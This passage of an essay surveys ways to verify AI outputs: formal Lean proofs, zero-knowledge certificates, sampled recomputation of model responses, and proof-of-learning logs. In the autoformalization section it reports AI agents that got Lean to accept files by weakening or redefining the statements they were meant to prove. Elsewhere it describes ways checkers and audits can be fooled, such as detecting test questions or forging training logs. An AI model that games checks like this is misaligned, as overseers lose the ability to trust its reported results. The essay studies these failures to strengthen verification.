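They also suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority. Suppose nine lawyers review every clause. If each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time. This greatly reduces honest mistakes, but it does not make a dishonest prover easier to catch. There are now 9,000 answers, and the prover can hide the bad clause by falsifying only five of them, so the share of false answers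 it needs falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,800. With any panel of several lawyers, that share stays between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000. Finding at least one of the five false answers with 95 per cent probability takes about 4,050 judgments, compared with 950 when one lawyer reviews each clause.

Repeating only the question about the cancellation clause would make the verdict robust, but a verifier who knew which clause mattered could read that clause directly.

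Redundancy does help if one fault affects many answers. A lawyer could say how the contract would settle each of 1,000 imagined disputes, instead of judging its clauses. If the cancellation clause led to the wrong result in hundreds of them, a few checks would find the fault. But the lawyer may have to read most of the contract to settle a single dispute, and the checks could still miss a faulty clause that matters only in rare cases.

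The main example in Guan and colleagues' paper has the same weakness. A language model reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. A single email may prove a violation, so one false answer may be enough to produce a false report of "no violation".

The verifier also has to know ε without knowing all the answers. Guan and colleagues calculated it for their digits from the full set of classifier answers. For a majority vote, the verifier can calculate it from the prover's own list, just as an election audit uses the reported margin. If the list shows 60 per cent in favour but only a minority really are, at least 10 per cent of the listed answers must be false. For a more complicated computation, it may be hard to work out how many false answers could change the output.

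Chen and colleagues do not settle which real oversight tasks are robust or whether redundancy can make others robust. They also assume someone has already specified the computation, including every question for the lawyer. If no question covers cancellation, the clause will pass even if the verifier checks every answer.

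## Which AI outputs can be produced in a form that allows such checks?

A contract needs a human judge, but a program can check some other AI outputs by itself. Someone has to set an exact standard first, and the producer usually has to record more than the output. Researchers have built such checks for four kinds of output:

| Output | Fixed in advance | What the producer adds | What the verifier reads | Left unchecked |
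|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Statement, definitions, axioms | Every step, in a formal language | The whole proof, or a short certificate | Whether the statement means what people intend |
| Model response | Model, rounding, settings, random seed | A log, sometimes with a fingerprint of the computation | A random sample of responses | Whether the response is true |
| Training run | Training program, settings, tolerance | Saved checkpoints and the order of the data | The checkpoints and a few retrained segments | Whether the data and the model are any good |
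| Answer with a proof | The problem and the verifier's rules | A certificate, or replies to questions | The answer and its proof | Anything outside the stated problem |

### Formal proofs

Lean has a *kernel*, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's model Claude, is a demanding case, taking up 61.6 GB in Sutherland's export. A separate checker called con-leche checked its 1.47 million definitions, lemmas and other entries in 3 minutes 15 seconds, using 64 parallel threads and about 50 GB of memory. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no version for people to read because written drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore gives about a quarter of that length.

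People still have to read the statement. In Lean's library Mathlib it takes one line: if ζ(s) = 0, the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even integer. That line uses a definition of ζ, which uses other definitions. Sutherland's export of this statement and four related ones, with the parts of Mathlib they depend on, comes to 351 MB, or 0.6 per cent of the full proof. Sutherland confirmed that the Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so Alpöge could not have altered any of it.

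The risk is greater when AI agents write the statements as well as the proofs. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had agents translate a hundred-page proof into 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days. The theorem is about a version of the low-degree test with two provers, whose shared quantum entanglement can correlate their answers without any messages.

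The agents sometimes got the Lean kernel to accept a file by changing the statements it was meant to prove. One lemma in the paper requires operators close to a given measurement, but an early Lean version allowed an operator on an unrelated one-dimensional space. Another early version defined a quantity as the expression it was supposed to equal, which made the equation true by definition. At one point only the main theorem carried Lean's marker for a missing proof, yet 114 of the 283 statements on the project's list were unfinished. Restoring the intended statements raised the number of markers from one to ten.

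At the end, one of the people who wrote the original proof compared the main statements with the published ones and read the underlying definitions with the team. This takes far less reading than going through the whole library, but it requires an expert. The work also exposed errors in the published proof, including two conditions that were too weak.

### Producers who attack the checker

A Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles, and one setting turns off the kernel, so successful compilation is weak evidence if the producer is untrusted. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of AI models on mathematical conjectures, therefore uses a program called Comparator, which compiles the submission in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly the trusted statement using only permitted axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities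 ran their checkers on an exported data file, which cannot execute code.

In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns that AI-generated Lean code needs such tests before anyone relies on it. About 45 per cent of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, but by mid-November nobody had systematically tested all of it.

The kernel can also have bugs. AI models became good at finding them in 2026, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, which has a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked.

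Some proofs contain calculations that are too slow for the kernel. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) ran its checks as compiled programs, which is 100 to 1,000 times faster than having the kernel evaluate them, and still used about 478,000 processor-hours. With this method, the reader has to trust Lean's compiler and several other programs as well as the kernel. In a test with an out-of-date compiled library, the method produced a proof of a contradiction that Lean accepted. The paper therefore adds a second proof that uses only the kernel.

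### Certificates that a checker accepted a proof

The producer can run a proof checker once and use a succinct argument to prove that it accepted, so other people don't have to rerun the kernel. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi to do this in zero knowledge. A company could then show that a secret program is safe without publishing a safety proof that would reveal how the program works. But zkPi covers only part of Lean, and its designers had to write the constraints for the checker by hand.

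Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, instead ran an existing checker, nanoda, inside a zkVM. This handles all of Lean, but so far only for tiny theorems. These are their figures for the theorem that n + m = m + n:

| Method | Time to produce | Time to verify | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the Lean proof directly | – | 2.6 ms | 61 KB |
| zkVM certificate | 2 minutes | 135 ms | 5.6 MB |
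| Compressed zero-knowledge certificate | 16 minutes | 276 ms | 4 KB |

Verifying either certificate takes much longer than checking such a short proof directly. However, the compressed certificate was about 4 KB and took less than 0.3 seconds to verify for all three theorems that Wang and colleagues tried. For the Riemann proof, a verifier would read about 4 KB instead of 61.6 GB.

The certificate would be slow to produce. The zkVM took about 46,000 times as long as the direct check. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads to check the Riemann proof, or about 37 hours of processor time, so at the same ratio the certificate would take nearly 200 years on one such machine. Graphics chips and a large network of rented provers would shorten this, but someone would have to pay for them. Few people would need the certificate, since dozens have already compiled the proof.

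The certificate identifies the checker and the theorem by their hashes, so the reader still has to know that those hashes belong to the right checker and theorem. The certificate is also only as reliable as the program inside it. Google used this technique in 2026 to announce a faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography without revealing the algorithm. Wang and colleagues report that Google's program had bugs, and that the security company Trail of Bits exploited them to make a valid certificate for an even faster algorithm, which Trail of Bits did not have.

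### Model responses

A customer who pays for a large language model may be getting a smaller or more coarsely rounded one, which is cheaper to run. A succinct proof would show whether the provider ran the promised model, but zkLLM's proofs took up to a thousand times as long as running the model. Recomputing a random sample of responses takes much less computation. If the provider cheats on 1 per cent of responses, the usual sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a million responses, recomputing that sample repeats only about 0.03 per cent of the provider's work.

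*DiFR* (2025) requires the parties to first fix the model's weights, the numerical precision, the settings for choosing words, and the *seed*, a number that determines all the random choices. A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, drawing it at random according to a list of probabilities. With the seed fixed, the auditor can repeat each draw without generating the response again. It runs the finished text through the model in a single pass and sees which token the model would have drawn at each position.

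As in refereed delegation, two honest computers may disagree because of rounding. Suppose the random number for one draw is 0.60000. On the provider's chip, the first token covers every number up to 0.60001, but on the auditor's chip it covers only those up to 0.59999, so the two machines choose different tokens. The disagreement does not spread, because the auditor continues from the provider's text. If it were generating its own response, everything after that point might differ.

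The auditor therefore has to decide whether rounding noise could explain the number of disagreements. Suppose honest machines disagree on 1 per cent of tokens, and a cheaper model would disagree on 5 per cent. A 300-token response then contains about three disagreements if the provider is honest and about 15 if it is not. If the disagreements are independent and the auditor rejects at eight or more, it wrongly rejects an honest response about 1 per cent of the time and misses a dishonest one less than 2 per cent of the time. If the cheaper model disagreed on only 1.5 per cent of tokens, the auditor would have to combine many responses to detect the difference.

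*TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider record evidence from an intermediate stage of the model's computation. The model produces a long list of numbers at that stage, and the provider stores a polynomial that takes the largest few values at their positions, much as a Reed–Solomon code stores a message. The auditor recomputes the list, finds its own largest numbers and evaluates the stored polynomial at their positions. If both parties ran the same model, most of the values nearly match. At a position the provider did not use, the polynomial will usually give an unrelated number.

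To allow for rounding, TOPLOC treats each number as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. Rounding usually changes only the last digits of the fraction, so the auditor counts how often the powers differ, measures how far apart the fractions are, and accepts if both are below set limits.

Any such tolerance lets a provider cheat in ways that look like rounding noise. Arun and colleagues' fixed order of operations would remove most of the noise, but it would slow the computation. The auditor also needs the model's weights, which a company may be willing to show only to someone it trusts. The sample has to come from real traffic, because a provider that recognised the auditor's test questions could use the right model for those and a cheaper one for everybody else.

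### Training runs

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposes that if two companies both claim to have trained the same model, the real trainer could prove its claim with a log of the training. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, each time after processing a small batch of data. The trainer saves the weights at regular checkpoints, along with the batches used in between. A verifier can load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and check whether the result is close to the saved weights. The verifier can't require an exact match, again because rounding can make the results differ slightly.

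A thief who has only the finished model might log a short training run of their own and attach the stolen weights at the end. The weights in the log then jump suddenly, so Jia and colleagues had the verifier check the largest changes first. In their experiment, the jump was so much larger than any real change that checking the largest step in each pass through the data was enough to catch it. For a run of 100 passes with 1,000 steps each, the verifier repeats only 100 of the 100,000 steps.

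They also pointed out how to defeat this rule. A thief who knows that the verifier checks only the largest change in each pass can briefly increase the step size to make a genuine change larger than the fake jump. The verifier then checks the genuine change and misses the jump.

Other forgeries exploit the tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes one in which the forger trains honestly for a short time, then constructs artificial training examples that move the weights to those of the stolen model in a single step. This takes less computation than honest training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) recommends a looser tolerance early in training and a tighter one later. It also suggests a cryptographic proof of the whole run, which would make forging take about as much computation as honest training. But even if proving cost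 only a hundred times as much as training, the proof for a $10 million run would cost $1 billion.

A regulator might want to know what data a model was trained on, but the trainer may be lying, for example by leaving illegal data out of the log. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if somebody can construct two valid logs with different data for the same model, the model would appear both to have used a certain document and not to have used it, and neither log could show which was true.

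*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines several checks. The verifier retrains a few segments of the training run and measures the error in each as a share of how far the weights moved. Retraining every segment would take too much compute, but retraining a few at random would probably miss a single forged one. The verifier therefore also runs tests that need less compute on every segment, such as looking for unusual jumps in the weights or in the model's error rate.

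Together these checks dealt with every attack on proof-of-learning that had been published by 2023. This is useful but weaker than the soundness bound of a PCP, which also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. Checking a log also cannot reveal a second training run that the company kept secret.

### Answers that come with proofs

A model can also prove that an answer is correct instead of proving how it was produced. Suppose a model gives 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462. The user can easily confirm that 21 divides both numbers, but this doesn't rule out a larger common divisor. If the model also supplies the coefficients 7 and −3, the user can check that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must then divide 21, so no common divisor is larger than 21.

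Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed *self-proving models*, which learn to prove to a fixed verifier that each answer is correct. The verifier's soundness holds for every question, however badly the model was trained, so the guarantee covers each answer rather than only the average. Poor training only reduces the share of answers the model can prove.

However, the user needs a suitable verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that people have to specify the verifier by hand, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts this with systems whose verifier is a trained model. A trained verifier could cover questions for which nobody can write exact rules, but its soundness would depend on its training.

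*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well ten current models act as provers without special training, using 100 tasks. Some tasks require a single certificate, such as a good solution to a scheduling-like puzzle, that a program can check. Others require several rounds of questions. In one of these, the model has to prove that two networks are different even if their vertices are renamed. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its vertex names and asks the model which one it picked. If the networks were the same apart from their names, the model could only guess, and would pass 23 rounds about once in 8 million attempts. The last group of tasks uses three existing formats: Lean, Dafny (a program-verification language) and DRAT (for proofs that a logical formula has no solution).

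The table gives the average number of tasks solved over three runs by two OpenAI models:

| Type of task | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single certificate | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Several rounds | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Lean, Dafny and DRAT | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All | 100 | 62.0 | 41.3 |

Many failures had little to do with mathematics. In the run that Shu and colleagues examined closely, mistakes in following the protocol or using tools occurred in 7 of Sol's 16 failures on the tasks with several rounds, and in 18 of Terra's 31. Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time to submit, raised Terra's score on these tasks from 9 to 14. A general hint about the mathematics did not raise the score, while a strategy for the specific problem raised it to 22. The models also depended heavily on writing and running code. Without it, Sol's score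 on 18 of the single-certificate tasks fell from 12 to 2.

These scores do not measure how many ordinary claims a model could prove, because the tasks were filtered. Shu and colleagues kept a task only if Sol could solve it within ten minutes when given the problem's hidden structure and a reference solution, and if at least one weaker model failed. With more time and human supervision, models can do far more. Lu and colleagues used the newer GPT-6 Astra to formalise a second theorem in about 300 hours, producing 118,732 lines of Lean.

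Every task in the benchmark also had a true statement to prove, so a failure means that the model could not prove something true, not that the verifier accepted something false. Such a failure is inconvenient but safe for a user who treats an unproved answer as unproved.

### A computation that ran and an output that is good

Sampled recomputation, training logs and SNARKs give evidence only that somebody ran a particular computation, not that its result is good. The proof about the greatest common divisor shows that the answer itself is right, even if a different model wrote it or the provider did less work than it promised.

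A proof that a computation ran shows that an output is good only if the computation reliably tests the output. A certificate from nanoda is evidence for a theorem because nanoda accepts only valid proofs. The certificate for Google's algorithm was weaker evidence because the program whose run it proved could accept false claims.

For most of what people ask AI systems to write, nobody has a program that can decide whether the result is good.
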